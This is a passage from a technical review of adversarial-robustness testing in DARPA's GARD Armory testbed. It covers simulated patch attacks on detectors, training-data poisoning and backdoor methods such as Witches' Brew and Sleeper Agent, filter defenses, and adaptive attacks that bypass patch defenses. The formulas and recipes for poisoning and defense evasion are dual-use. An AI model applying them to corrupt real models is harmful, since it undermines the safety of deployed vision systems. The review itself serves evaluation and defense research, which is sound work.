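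In three rows, two for colour detectors and one for the multi-person tracker, the attacked model did worse with compression than without it. Compression also reduced the accuracy of all three models when there was no attack. It removes detail that a model needs to recognize small or distant objects, and a large, bold patch can survive that loss better than those objects can.

The 0.29 for overhead images with depth is misleading. Compression raised that detector's score by 0.02 under Robust DPatch, but by 0.04 without an attack. The detector did slightly better on compressed images in this sample of 20, which is unrelated to resisting a patch, but DFOM still counts the improvement as recovered damage.

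On D-APRICOT, Robust DPatch's success rate rose from 56% to 61% with compression. It rose at every panel size, by 9 points for small panels, 4 for medium and 8 for large. Each increase is small enough to be due to chance, and even together they are weak evidence that compression helped the attacker, but they give no sign that it worked as a defense.

Armory's developers published no defended score under Adversarial Patch for the colour detectors or the multi-person tracker. They explained that the attack calculated its gradients with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and their JPEG defense was not written in PyTorch. The attack could not differentiate through the compression, so it could not run against the defended model. On the overhead development images, it had cut the undefended colour detector's score from 0.65 to 0.05, and the published results don't show whether compression would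 have made any difference.

The developers could have avoided this gap. Attackers had long handled steps with no usable gradient by running the real step forwards and substituting a simple approximation when calculating the gradient. A compressed picture looks much like the original, so the approximation can treat compression as changing nothing. The developers could have used this method to report a defended score, though perhaps not the lowest one possible.

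These figures also reflect only one point in Armory's development. In later releases listed on Ecosyste.ms, the developers changed the method for choosing each step in the CARLA attacks and added test results for tracking several people. A team comparing its defense with the baseline needs scores from the same release.

### What happened when the simulator drew the patch

Xu and colleagues, most of them at Intel, later rebuilt the 20 overhead scenes, applied each attack pattern to its panel as a texture and rendered the scenes in CARLA, a step that GARD's scoring had left out. They then ran Armory's detector for vehicles and pedestrians on the rendered images.

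CARLA's renderer has no usable gradient, so they applied the same kind of substitution to the rendering. With $r(p)$ for a simple digital insertion of the pattern and $c(p)$ for CARLA's finished picture, the attack works on

$$g(p) = r(p) + \mathrm{sg}\big[c(p) - r(p)\big]$$

where sg, short for "stop gradient", makes the software treat the bracket as a constant when it calculates the gradient. Suppose the simple insertion gives a pixel a value of 200 and CARLA, because of shade, gives it 80. The bracket is −120 and the sum is 80, so the detector receives CARLA's value. The gradient comes from the simple insertion, in which brightening the pattern brightens the pixel. This is also true in CARLA, so the attack moves in the right direction even if it misjudges the amount.

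The table gives the detector's average precision at an IoU of 0.5. Some attacks started from a street-art image supplied with CARLA and could change each pixel value only slightly.

| Pattern on the panel, rendered by CARLA | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Plain green | 44.7% |
| Unaltered street art | 43.3% |
| Street art, changes of at most 2 out of 255 | 33.2% |
| Street art, changes of at most 4 out of 255 | 17.1% |
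| Street art, changes of at most 8 out of 255 | 4.2% |
| Unlimited changes, optimized without CARLA's rendering | 38.7% |
| Unlimited changes, optimized with CARLA's rendering | 0.0% |

The last two rows are the most important for GARD's tests. A pattern optimized only through simple digital insertion lost most of its effect when CARLA rendered it, even though the attacker could use any colours. When the same attack included CARLA in the optimization, the detector's score fell to zero. This contrast isolates the value of accounting for the real imaging process much better than comparing Robust DPatch with Adversarial Patch does.

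A score from a digitally inserted patch can therefore exaggerate the danger of that particular pattern, which might fail in a real street. It can also exaggerate the strength of the defense, because an attacker who optimizes for the street could do better. The experiment probably overstates the problem for Armory, though, because it corrected the inserted patch only for perspective, while GARD's scenes also came with lighting data for adjusting the patch.

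The zero also depends on an attacker who knows the detector and can have CARLA render the exact scene at every step, with the same light and camera position. Xu's team did not combine the method with Expectation over Transformation, so they did not test whether the patterns survive a change of view. They suggested this for later work.

They also tested the idea physically. They printed six altered photographs on an office laser printer, photographed the sheets with a phone and gave the cropped results to a classifier, which had labelled five of the six unaltered prints correctly. When ordinary projected gradient descent changed pixel values by at most 4 out of 255, the classifier still labelled three correctly. It labelled none correctly when the team printed and photographed the pictures again after each step and used the results to guide the next one. The sample was very small, and a real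 attacker could seldom practise on the victim's own camera. Still, the result is evidence against relying on printing and photography alone to remove small perturbations.

### REAP and CARLA-GeAR

REAP, the road-sign benchmark by Hingun and colleagues, inserts digital patches much as GARD's CARLA tests did, but into real street photographs. Its users therefore don't have to ask whether a detector behaves normally on computer graphics, but they cannot move the camera, change the weather or repeat a scene with one thing altered.

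Hingun's team warned that earlier digital tests could mislead because they ignored real-world factors such as a sign's position, its angle and the light. Their own results support the warning, since existing attacks failed on most of the images in their benchmark, REAP. Adversarial Patch had near-total success on GARD's overhead scenes, but those tests had different targets and goals. REAP's patches sit on the sign that the detector is supposed to recognize, while a GARD patch can lower the detector's score by filling the picture with false objects. REAP is also far larger than GARD's detection sets of 15 to 31 images, so its averages are less likely to depend on a few unusual scenes.

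CARLA-GeAR, from the Sant'Anna School in Pisa, is closer to the Intel–MITRE tool. It is a toolbox that generates datasets in the CARLA simulator for evaluating robustness to adversarial attacks. Its developers were interested in more than object detection, noting that attacks also work on semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel, and on estimating depth from a picture. Since there was still no general defense, they saw photorealistic driving simulators as a way to study attacks on physical objects. Using a simulator gives researchers the control over each scene that REAP lacks, but the results depend on how faithfully CARLA imitates a street and a camera.

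## 2020–2023: tests with poisoned training data

Armory's poisoning scenarios give the attacker access to the training data, whereas the attacks on simulated scenes change the inputs to a trained model. An evaluator corrupts part of a dataset, trains a model on it and checks whether the model makes the errors the attacker wanted.

GARD added these tests gradually. In Armory's public code, the settings files for the first four evaluations cover traffic signs and satellite scenes. The files for the sixth add spoken commands, and those for the seventh add object detectors.

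### Four ways to poison a classifier

Armory's *Poisoning* (2022) uses "source class" for the class the attacker wants the model to get wrong and "target class" for the wrong answer. In the table, the source class is stop signs and the target class is speed limit signs.

| Attack | Change to the training pictures | Change to the labels | What the attacker does later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label backdoor | Adds a trigger to some stop signs | Relabels them as speed limits | Adds the trigger to a stop sign |
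| Clean-label backdoor | Adds a trigger and faint changes to some speed limit signs | None | Adds the trigger to a stop sign |
| Witches' Brew | Makes faint changes to speed limit signs | None | Nothing, but must choose the exact test picture beforehand |
| Sleeper Agent | Makes faint changes, with no visible trigger | None | Adds the trigger to a stop sign |

The dirty-label backdoor is the simplest of these attacks. The attacker pastes a small image of bullet holes onto some stop signs and relabels them as speed limit signs. No other training picture has bullet holes, so the model can fit the data by learning to classify stop signs with bullet holes as speed limit signs. In the audio version, the attacker mixes a short noise, such as a whistle or a clap, into the recording.

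The attack is harder if the attacker cannot change labels, because a model that can already recognize speed limit signs learns little from bullet holes added to them. The clean-label backdoor therefore also alters the pixels slightly to weaken the signs' natural features, so that the model relies more on the trigger. Armory's *Scenarios* instead describes the trigger as being on source-class training pictures, which is probably a mistake. Correctly labeled stop signs with bullet holes would teach the model to associate bullet holes with stop signs, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants.

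Witches' Brew has no trigger. The attacker picks one or more test pictures and leaves them untouched. Let $x_t$ be such a picture and $y_a$ the wrong label the attacker wants for it. If the attacker could put this pair into the training data, the gradient $\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_t, y_a)$ would determine how each training step moved the weights. The attack imitates that effect with $n$ correctly labelled pictures $x_i$ by looking for small changes $\delta_i$ that solve

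$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; 1 - \cos\Big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_t, y_a),\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)\Big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If it is close to 1, a developer who trains on the altered speed limit signs also pushes the model towards mislabelling one particular stop sign.

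Sleeper Agent uses the same kind of matching, but the gradient it imitates comes from stop signs with the trigger on them. The trigger never appears in the training data, so an inspector searching for a repeated sticker will not find one. The method is a form of transfer attack, because the attacker computes the changes on a surrogate, a separate model trained for the purpose, and does not need to know the design of the victim's model.

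### Poisoning an object detector

Object detectors learn from bounding boxes as well as labels, so an attacker has more to corrupt. Armory's *Object Detection Poisoning* describes four attacks, collectively called BadDet, that Armory runs against the YOLOv3 detector.

| Attack | Trigger in the training pictures | Change to boxes and labels | Intended error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional misclassification | Inside the box of every source-class object | New label for those objects | An object with the trigger gets the target label |
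| Global misclassification | Once in the picture | Target label for every object | All objects in the picture get the target label |
| Object disappearance | Inside the box of every source-class object | Boxes and labels deleted | The detector misses the object |
| Object generation | At a random spot | False box with the target label | The detector reports an object that is not there |

In each case the attacker poisons only a fraction of the pictures. All four are dirty-label attacks, so the attacker has to edit the annotation files.

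Each attack has its own success rate. For disappearance, it is the share of source-class boxes that no prediction overlaps sufficiently. This includes objects the detector would have missed anyway, so the rate means little without the miss rate on clean pictures. The scores also depend on the evaluator's confidence threshold, which Armory sets to only 0.05 by default because the detector is not very confident after about 50 passes through the training data. As in APRICOT's scoring, a low threshold favours attacks that create false objects over attacks that hide real ones. For regional misclassification and disappearance, Armory removes any box too small to hold the trigger, so those results do not cover the smallest objects.

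### What "10% poisoned" means

The share of poisoned data is the usual measure of an attacker's budget. Armory calculates it as a fraction of the source class for a dirty-label backdoor, but as a fraction of the whole dataset for Witches' Brew, although that attack alters only the target class.

In a dataset with ten classes of 500 pictures each, the dirty-label attack at a setting of 10% alters 50 pictures, or 1% of the data. At the same setting, Witches' Brew with one target class alters 500, the entire class. Raising the setting to 20% or 30% doesn't change the number for Witches' Brew, because Armory caps it at the size of the class. A graph of the attack's success against the setting would therefore flatten after 10%, even if altering more pictures would have helped the attacker.

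The documentation describes the settings format as "complex and disorganized", with some values apparently copied from file to file whether or not the test needs them. The number of altered pictures is a better basis for comparing two results than the percentage.

### Why ordinary accuracy stays high

An attacker who wants a backdoor to go unnoticed needs the model to work normally without the trigger. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* contrasts this with traditional poisoning, which aims to make a model unreliable in general. Planting a backdoor hardly conflicts with preserving the model's normal behavior. In the ten-class example, 450 stop signs keep their correct labels, and the model can learn the usual rule from them and a separate rule for bullet holes.

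Armory's main scores for backdoors are:

- accuracy on clean test pictures from all classes;
- accuracy on clean test pictures from the source class;
- accuracy on all classes after the attacker adds the trigger to the source-class pictures;
- the attack success rate, which is the share of source-class pictures with the trigger that the model assigns to the target class.

All four are high when an attack works well. Suppose a test set has ten classes of 100 pictures each, and the model labels 95% of each class correctly, for a total of 950 out of 1,000. If the trigger makes it label 95 of the stop signs as speed limits, it still gets the other five right, along with 855 pictures in the other nine classes. Its overall accuracy is 86%, even though the attack succeeds 95% of the time.

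The third score can fall by at most the source class's share of the test data, which is a tenth here and would be a fiftieth with 50 equal classes. This affects DFOM, which is unreliable when an attack does little damage. If an evaluator calculated DFOM from overall accuracy, the damage in the 50-class case would be at most two percentage points. Accuracy on source-class pictures with the trigger would be a much better basis for DFOM.

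Witches' Brew needs different scores because nobody alters the test pictures. Armory's *Witches' Brew Poisoning* lists the attack's success rate on the chosen pictures and the model's accuracy on those pictures and on all others. The May 2022 edition of Armory's *Poisoning* listed only the two accuracies, which do not show whether a mislabelled picture received the attacker's label or another wrong one. An evaluator has to specify every chosen picture, and the documentation's examples use three. With three, the success rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so a useful test has to repeat the attack with many different pictures.

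Repeating the attack is slow because this poison takes much longer to compute than a backdoor. Armory lets users save a poisoned dataset, and it checks that the dataset matches the requested settings before reloading it. Every defense is then tested on the same data, but the attack, like APRICOT's printed patches, doesn't adapt to each defense.

### Filters that look for poisoned examples

Most of Armory's baseline defenses are filters, which remove suspicious examples before the final training run. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues proposed one in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). The defender first trains a model on the suspect data and records its internal activations for every example. An algorithm then uses these activations to split the examples under each label into two groups. The model uses different features to classify ordinary speed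 limit signs and relabelled stop signs, so the two should form separate groups. The defender discards the smaller group if it looks suspicious.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) also starts from the idea that a corrupted label covers two populations, a large clean one and a small poisoned one. The filter gives each example a score

$$s_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

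where $R(x_i)$ is the model's internal representation of the example, $\bar{R}$ is the average for that label, and $v$ is the direction in which the representations vary most. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores.

In the ten-class example, the speed limit label covers 500 clean pictures and 50 relabelled stop signs. If the clean pictures all lie at 0 along $v$ and the poisoned ones at 11, the average is 1, so each clean picture scores 1 and each poisoned one scores 100. Real pictures are more spread out, but the filter can still work if the gap between the two groups is large compared with that spread. With 500 poisoned pictures, the average would be 5.5 and every picture would score 30.25, so the filter could not tell the groups apart. Activation clustering has a related problem, because the two groups would be the same size.

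Both methods do even worse against Witches' Brew at 10% poisoning. The attack alters every picture in the target class, so there is no clean majority to compare the altered pictures with.

Armory includes two other filters as reference points. The random filter discards examples without examining them. If it removes a tenth of the 5,000 pictures, it removes about five of the 50 poisoned ones, and the poisoned share stays at 1%. A real filter that removes the same number should do clearly better. The perfect filter removes all the poisoned examples and nothing else. No real defender knows in advance which examples are poisoned, so Armory's developers put this filter in the code that runs the scenario, outside the part reserved for defenses.

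Even a perfect filter may not give the best result. Against Witches' Brew at 10%, it would delete all 500 speed limit signs, so the model could not learn that class and its accuracy on a balanced test could not exceed 90%. A defense that kept the pictures but disrupted the faint changes could do better. DP-InstaHide, another of Armory's baselines, does this by blending training pictures together and adding noise.

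Armory reports each filter's true and false positives and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. If a filter removes 100 pictures, including 40 of the 50 poisoned ones, its precision is 0.4, its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.53. The attack success rate against a model trained on the filtered data is a more useful measure because, unlike these figures, it shows whether the ten remaining poisoned pictures are enough to create the backdoor.

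The settings files for Armory's speech tests cover undefended models with 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% poisoning, but the files for the defenses use only 10%. The files for the Sleeper Agent attack follow the same pattern, with undefended tests up to 50%. Poisoning 10% of one class may be a reasonable standard, but a defender does not know the true rate. A filter also needs testing on clean data, because most developers who install one will not be under attack. Armory has a setting that turns the poisoning off for this purpose.

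### Discarding unusual but clean data

A filter that looks for unusual examples may remove legitimate ones, such as stop signs covered in snow, and the final model may then fail on them. GARD's poisoning group devised measures to detect this. A separate model produces activations for the data, and an algorithm divides each class into typical examples and outliers. For a class $C$ with parts $C_1$ and $C_2$, the Filter Bias is

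$$SPD_f(C) = \frac{f(C_1)}{|C_1|} - \frac{f(C_2)}{|C_2|}$$

where $f$ counts the examples the filter removes. Suppose a class has 450 typical pictures and 50 unusual ones, and the filter removes 45 of the first and 10 of the second. The rates are 10% and 20%, and the Filter Bias is −0.10. Model Bias is the same calculation with correct answers in place of removals. A value near 0 means the two groups fare about equally.

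The outliers may have nothing in common that a person would care about, and Armory presents the division as only one possible way to define a minority. The outliers may also include poisoned examples. The formula does not restrict the count to clean examples, so a filter that correctly removes unusual-looking poison could appear biased.

Armory also reports a p-value from a chi-squared test of the same counts and describes higher values as less bias. The p-value is a poor measure of the size of the bias because it also depends on the number of pictures. For the class of 500, the standard formula gives a p-value of about 0.03. With ten times as many pictures and the same removal rates, it falls below one in a billion, although the filter is no more biased.

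Another measure, filter perplexity, compares classes with each other. Let $w_i$ be the share of all wrongly removed examples that belong to class $i$, and $c_i$ that class's share of all clean data. The documentation defines perplexity as

$$\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i \log\frac{w_i}{c_i}\Big)$$

and gives its range as 0 to 1, with 1 for identical distributions. Both statements cannot be right. The sum, known as the KL divergence, is never negative, so this formula gives 1 for identical distributions and more than 1 for any others. If all the wrongly removed examples came from one of ten equal classes, the result would be 10.

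The stated range fits the same formula with a minus sign in front of the sum, which would give 0.1 in that case. The developers probably left the sign out of the documentation, but a user should confirm this in the code before comparing scores. Neither version measures how much clean data the filter removed. A filter that wrongly discards two pictures from one class gets the same score as one that discards 200.

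### How results change under a common protocol

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), a benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, found that the reported success of poisoning attacks across the literature often depended on particular network designs and training procedures, some of them unrealistic. An attack that looked dangerous in its inventors' experiment might therefore pose little threat to a developer who trained a model differently. Armory's shared settings address this problem.

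The benchmark also did not compare attacks by the percentage of data poisoned, because an attack's success at a given percentage can depend strongly on the size of the dataset, which researchers had not standardized. One percent is 50 pictures in a dataset of 5,000 but 500 in a dataset of 50,000. Armory's definitions of the percentage also vary, which makes such comparisons harder even within that testbed.

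Some supposedly clean-label attacks also produced pictures that did not look natural or correctly labelled to a person inspecting them. This undermines the main reason for using such attacks, which is to get past whoever checks the data.

A common protocol ranks attacks fairly for the networks and datasets it includes, but a developer with another network may get a different ranking. Armory's standard models for traffic signs and small photographs are fairly small networks, and a person could inspect their training data much more easily than a collection of millions of web pictures.

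### Who could place data in a training set?

A dirty-label attacker has to change both the examples and their labels. A dishonest annotator, an intruder with access to the stored files, or a supplier of finished datasets could do this. For the other attacks on classifiers, it could be enough to publish altered pictures online and wait for a developer to collect them. The developer's own annotators would then label them correctly, as the attacker wants. But the attacker cannot be sure that a developer will collect enough of the pictures, whereas Armory always places the chosen number in the dataset.

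These attacks still use small norm-bounded changes, which GARD was supposed to move beyond. Sleeper Agent limits the largest change to any pixel value, and the faint changes in the clean-label backdoor and Witches' Brew serve a similar purpose. The limit is easier to justify here than for an altered stop sign, because a person who labels a picture may look at it closely, but it is less relevant if nobody inspects the data. The changes must also survive any resizing and compression before training, which an attacker who publishes pictures online does not control.

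The later stage of the attack can be harder to carry out in the street. Someone could put a bullet-hole sticker on a real sign or whistle near a microphone, but Armory adds both triggers digitally. Witches' Brew suits an attacker who will upload one known file, but it works poorly with a roadside camera, which will never take exactly the picture the attacker planned for. Outside Armory, researchers have used physical triggers such as sunglasses and tennis balls.

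A developer may also retrain a model later, possibly on cleaner data. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* tests, among other conditions, whether triggers persist during retraining, while Armory's main scores measure a model after it has been trained on the poisoned data, before any retraining.

More recent work suggests the attacker's task is simpler in some respects. Researchers have built image backdoors by changing only the training labels, which an outsourced annotator could do. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) tested label changes on a model that distinguishes vehicles by sound. Relabelling 48 truck recordings as cars made the model classify 95.7% of unaltered truck recordings in the test set as cars (95% confidence interval 88% to 100%, over three training runs). Overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the clean model's 87.6%.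 Unlike a backdoor, this attack needs no trigger, so it can affect any truck recording, and checking accuracy by class would probably expose it.

Again, it is unclear what the reported percentage refers to. The paper describes the 48 recordings as 0.5% of the truck recordings used for training. That would leave more than 9,500 truck recordings with correct labels, which makes such a high success rate hard to explain. If the 0.5% refers to the whole training set instead, the attacker may have relabelled a large part of a rare class, and the result is much less surprising.

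## 2020–2026: what the tests showed about defenses

Unlike a filter for poisoned data, which runs before the final training run, a defense against patches has to run on every image the finished model receives. Many published patch defenses look for the patch and erase it. GARD helped fund two of these, PatchZero and Segment and Complete.

### Finding the patch and erasing it

In *Segment and Complete*, a team from Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland trained a small network, called a segmenter, to mark every pixel that belongs to a patch. The defense blackens the marked pixels and passes the picture to an ordinary object detector, which needs no retraining. The team first trained the segmenter on 50,000 pictures with patches computed to attack the detector, then also on patches designed to escape the segmenter itself.

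An attacker may still hide part of a patch from the segmenter, and that part can go on misleading the detector. The defense therefore has a completion step, which assumes that the patch is a square of one of a few known sizes. It compares the segmenter's marks with every possible square of side $s$ and blackens each square that satisfies

$$\frac{d_H(\hat{M}, M_s)}{s^2} \le \gamma$$

Here $\hat{M}$ is the set of marked pixels, $M_s$ is the square, $d_H$ is the number of pixels on which they differ, and $\gamma$ is a tolerance. If the real patch satisfies the condition, the step covers all of it.

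If the segmenter misses a strip covering a fifth of a 100-by-100-pixel patch and marks nothing outside the patch, its mask differs from the patch by 2,000 pixels out of 10,000, or 0.2. The defense starts with a tolerance of 0.1, finds no square that fits, and raises the tolerance to 0.37, where the real patch qualifies. Some squares shifted slightly to one side also qualify, so the defense blackens a little of the background too. The guarantee holds only if the segmenter has found most of the patch, which an attacker can try to prevent.

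The team ran its tests on 1,000 pictures from COCO and 1,000 satellite images from xView, with one square patch at a random place in each. The attack computed a new patch for each picture over 200 steps. In the table, the standard attack targets only the detector, not the defense. The scores are mAP with patches of 100 by 100 pixels.

| Defense | COCO: clean | Standard | Adaptive | xView: clean | Standard | Adaptive |
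|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.490 | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.272 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Adversarial training | 0.402 | 0.186 | 0.186 | 0.222 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| JPEG compression | 0.456 | 0.372 | 0.180 | 0.233 | 0.159 | 0.083 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 0.427 | 0.352 | 0.159 | 0.191 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| Segment and Complete | 0.490 | 0.450 | 0.440 | 0.272 | 0.232 | 0.221 |

Local gradient smoothing blurs areas where the pixel values change sharply. Like JPEG compression, it looked useful until the attack took it into account.

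Most of Segment and Complete's strength came from training the segmenter against attacks on itself. A version trained only on ready-made patches scored 0.187 on COCO under the adaptive attack. A second round of training, using attacks on the segmenter, raised the score to 0.405, and the completion step raised it to 0.440.

The detector reported the attacker's target in 11 of APRICOT's 138 development photographs without the defense and in 3 with it. The team had trained the segmenter on the larger APRICOT test set, using the outlines in APRICOT-Mask, so its training data included patches made by the same method as the six in the development photographs. The patches were also already printed, so the attack could not be adapted to the defense.

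*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) applied the same basic idea to classifiers, object detectors and video models. A network marks the patch, and the defense repaints it with the average colour of the dataset. Each mark is a yes-or-no decision with no usable gradient, so the adaptive attack calculates a gradient from a smooth curve instead.

This University of Southern California team also trained in two stages. An untrained patch finder gives misleading gradients, so they began with patches made without regard to it and switched to adaptive patches once it worked reasonably well. The next table gives accuracy, or average precision for object detection, under Masked PGD. In the last column, the defense is given the patch's exact location.

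| Test | Clean, undefended | Attacked, undefended | PatchZero, standard attack | PatchZero, adaptive attack | Perfect patch finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, 2% patch | 81.6% | 14.4% | 75.6% | 55.5% | 81.4% |
| RESISC-45 overhead scenes, 9% patch | 92.9% | 3.0% | 87.5% | 81.2% | 87.8% |
| Pascal VOC object detection | 49.2% | 6.5% | 41.5% | 35.1% | 43.0% |
| UCF101 videos, 10% patch | 94.6% | 4.0% | – | 82.7% | 93.1% |

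The adaptive attack lowered PatchZero's score by 20 points on ImageNet but only 6 on the overhead scenes, probably because ImageNet is more varied. Unlike someone printing a sticker, the attacker in the object-detection test could change each value inside the patch by at most 0.3, on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1.

The last column shows the most that erasing a patch could achieve in these tests. On Pascal VOC, even a perfect patch finder left the detector six points below its clean score, because the patch hides part of the scene and erasing it doesn't restore what was behind it. The PatchZero paper also reports failures where a patch resembled the texture behind it, or where the defense missed a few pixels at the edge.

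"PatchZero" tests one version of its defense on D-APRICOT, GARD's green-screen dataset, after training it only on square patches. Masked PGD lowered the undefended detector's mAP from 0.273 to zero, and the defense kept it at 0.207 on a mixture of diamonds, octagons and rectangles. This is good evidence that the method transfers to new shapes but weaker evidence that it is secure, because the paper does not specify whether the attack also targeted the part of the defense that finds patches.

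### Adversarial training on patches

In adversarial training, a developer instead trains the model itself on pictures containing adversarial patches, so an attacker has no separate component to bypass. *Segment and Complete* therefore reports identical standard and adaptive scores for this method.

Adversarial training helped classification much more than detection. On RESISC-45 scenes, Xu and colleagues used it to raise accuracy under Masked PGD from 3.0% to 71.8%, though accuracy on clean pictures fell from 92.9% to 83.9%. On Pascal VOC, it raised average precision under attack only from 6.5% to 16.8%. In the Segment and Complete tests on COCO, detectors trained this way gained four points under attack but lost nearly nine on clean pictures.

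Each round of training these detectors on COCO took 32 hours on ten graphics processors, so the Segment and Complete team stopped after ten rounds and acknowledged that longer training or better settings might have helped. They also ran the COCO-trained model on APRICOT, where it reported the attacker's target slightly more often than the undefended detector did. They attributed this to differences between the photographs in APRICOT and those in COCO.

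### What a certificate guarantees

Tests of this kind show only that a defense withstood the patches somebody tried. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no patch within stated limits can change the model's correct answer for a particular picture. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model, so nobody needs to search for a better attack within those limits.

Derandomized smoothing, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published in 2020 before working on Segment and Complete, gives the simplest example. The classifier sees one narrow vertical band of the picture at a time and votes for a label, and the label with the most votes wins. If the bands are $s$ pixels wide, a patch $m$ pixels wide can touch at most $m+s-1$ of them. Each band it touches can at worst move one vote from the right label to a rival, which reduces the lead by two. The result is therefore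 safe if

$$n_1 - n_2 > 2(m+s-1)$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up.

In a picture with 32 bands, each 4 pixels wide, a patch 5 pixels wide touches at most 8 bands, so the right label must lead by more than 16 votes for the picture to be certified. If it wins by 26 votes to 6, the lead is 20, and no patch of that width can overturn the result, whatever its pattern or position. A patch 8 pixels wide can touch 11 bands, which requires a lead of more than 22, so the same picture has no certificate against a patch of that width.

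PatchCleanser (2021), by Chong Xiang and colleagues, masks part of the picture and moves the mask until it has covered every place where a patch of the assumed size could be. If the classifier gives the same label every time, the defense accepts it. Otherwise, the defense takes each masked picture that produced a minority label and adds a second mask, trying every position in turn. It accepts the minority label only if the classifier gives that label every time. If no minority label passes this test, the defense uses the majority label.

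The proof applies when the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. If the first mask hides the patch, the classifier gives the right label, and adding a second mask cannot change it. If the first mask leaves the patch visible and the label is wrong, a second mask that hides the patch changes the label, so the defense rejects the wrong one. The proof no longer applies if the patch is larger than the assumed size, because no mask covers it. Bigger masks hide more of the object, so the proof applies to fewer pictures.

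Running all these masks is slow. In the PatchZero comparison, PatchCleanser took 758 minutes to process ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, while PatchZero took 12 and the undefended classifier took 8. Xu and colleagues concluded that PatchZero was better, based on the attack that ignored PatchZero's patch finder. Under the adaptive attack, PatchZero's accuracy was 55.5%, lower than PatchCleanser's 64.3% under Masked PGD. They did not run an adaptive attack on PatchCleanser, so the comparison doesn't show which defense is stronger.

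ObjectSeeker, another defense by Xiang's group, applies masking to object detectors. It draws lines across the picture and blanks out everything on one side of each line in turn. It then runs the detector on each remaining part and combines the results. If a patch lies entirely in the blanked part, it cannot hide an object in the rest.

Ma, Aldeen and colleagues wrote in *DISPATCH* (2025) that ObjectSeeker assumes a single patch but does not need to know its shape, size or position. Zheng and colleagues wrote that ObjectSeeker needs limits on both the number of patches and their size. Both descriptions can be right if the defense can run without knowing the patch's size but the proof has to cover every place a patch of a given size could be.

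The assumption about the number of patches matters because one cut may not remove two patches on opposite sides of an object. Ma's team put a patch on every person in photographs from INRIA-Person, a pedestrian dataset, so most of the photographs contained several patches. One attack lowered the mAP of an undefended Faster R-CNN from 0.963 to 0.510. With ObjectSeeker the mAP was 0.184, so the defense made detection worse in this test.

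Zheng's group got a very different result when they kept closer to ObjectSeeker's assumptions. ObjectSeeker raised Faster R-CNN's average precision for people from 0.437 to 0.715 with one patch, and from 0.410 to 0.710 with two. They gave no score for three patches and warned that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of patches. NutNet, which has no proven guarantee, reached 0.861 with one patch and 0.836 with two. A user of ObjectSeeker therefore gives up some measured performance for a guarantee, which covers only attacks that hide objects. APRICOT's patches instead make detectors report objects that aren't there, and Ma's group left ObjectSeeker out of their tests on that dataset.

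### Two defenses that failed when the scene changed

Some defenses fail even when the attack stays the same. In the CARLA simulator, Liu and colleagues put an adversarial patch on a wall and tested a defense that removes the background from a video. With a fixed camera, the background stays the same from frame to frame, so the defense removed the patch along with the wall. The team then changed one setting so that the camera moved slightly, and the defense left the patch in place.

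They also tested a detector of unnatural image statistics, which looks for odd colours, fine detail, and strong hue and saturation. Its developers had trained it on low-resolution pictures, and it found the patch in one such picture. At a higher resolution, its map of fine detail put the patch in the wrong place, while its colour map still included the patch but also marked many harmless areas.

Liu's team showed these failures in example pictures but did not measure how often they occur. The examples are still enough to show that each defense depended on a condition its developers had not varied. A camera on a driving car is always moving, and cameras differ in resolution, so both failures would matter in practice even if the attacker did not know about the defense.

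### Why adaptive attacks decide the comparison

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses theyselected from leading conferences. The defenses' inventors had already tried adaptive attacks on them. Tramèr's group found that no single strategy worked every time, and that an evaluator had to work out what each defense depended on.

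The COCO table shows how much this can alter a comparison between patch defenses. JPEG compression looked fairly good under the standard attack, with a DFOM (the share of the damage that a defense undoes) of 0.66, but it scored 0.10 under the adaptive attack.

Segment and Complete withstood its inventors' adaptive attack, with a DFOM of 0.86. The team had tried three ways of getting gradients through the completion step and reported results for the strongest. In 2025, however, Zheng and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on a range of defenses and found Segment and Complete easy to bypass. Their patches differed from those the segmenter had learned to find, because each had to work on many pictures of people, while the original attack made a new patch for every picture. Their result shows that the first adaptive test had not found the worst case.

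An adaptive attack can also be too weak to test a defense, as happened with DISPATCH, the defense that Ma's group proposed. DISPATCH uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to redraw the whole picture in two passes. Each pass fills half the squares of a fine checkerboard, using the other half as context. The defense then compares the redrawn picture with the original, treats the pixels that changed most as the patch, and replaces them with the redrawn ones.

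To attack it, Ma and colleagues optimized patches on the combined loss

$$L = L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha L_{\text{DISPATCH}}$$

The added term penalizes any difference between the patch and its redrawn version, because a patch that changes little when redrawn should go unnoticed. The table gives the YOLOv3 detector's mAP on INRIA-Person for different weights on that term.

| Weight $\alpha$ | Undefended | With DISPATCH |
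|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary attack) | 0.498 | 0.903 |
| 0.5 | 0.761 | 0.908 |
| 1 | 0.802 | 0.908 |
| 5 | 0.857 | 0.904 |

Ma's group took these scores as evidence of strong robustness. But the adaptive patches were no better than the ordinary ones against the defended detector, and much worse against the undefended detector. An attacker who knows the defense can always set the added term's weight to zero, which gives the ordinary attack, so if an adaptive attack does worse than that, its search has failed. The two terms pulled the patch in opposite directions at almost every step, which may mean that the defense is hard to evade or that the added term was a poor choice. A patch can change a great deal when redrawn and still mislead the detector, so a better test would optimize the detector's final error through the whole process.

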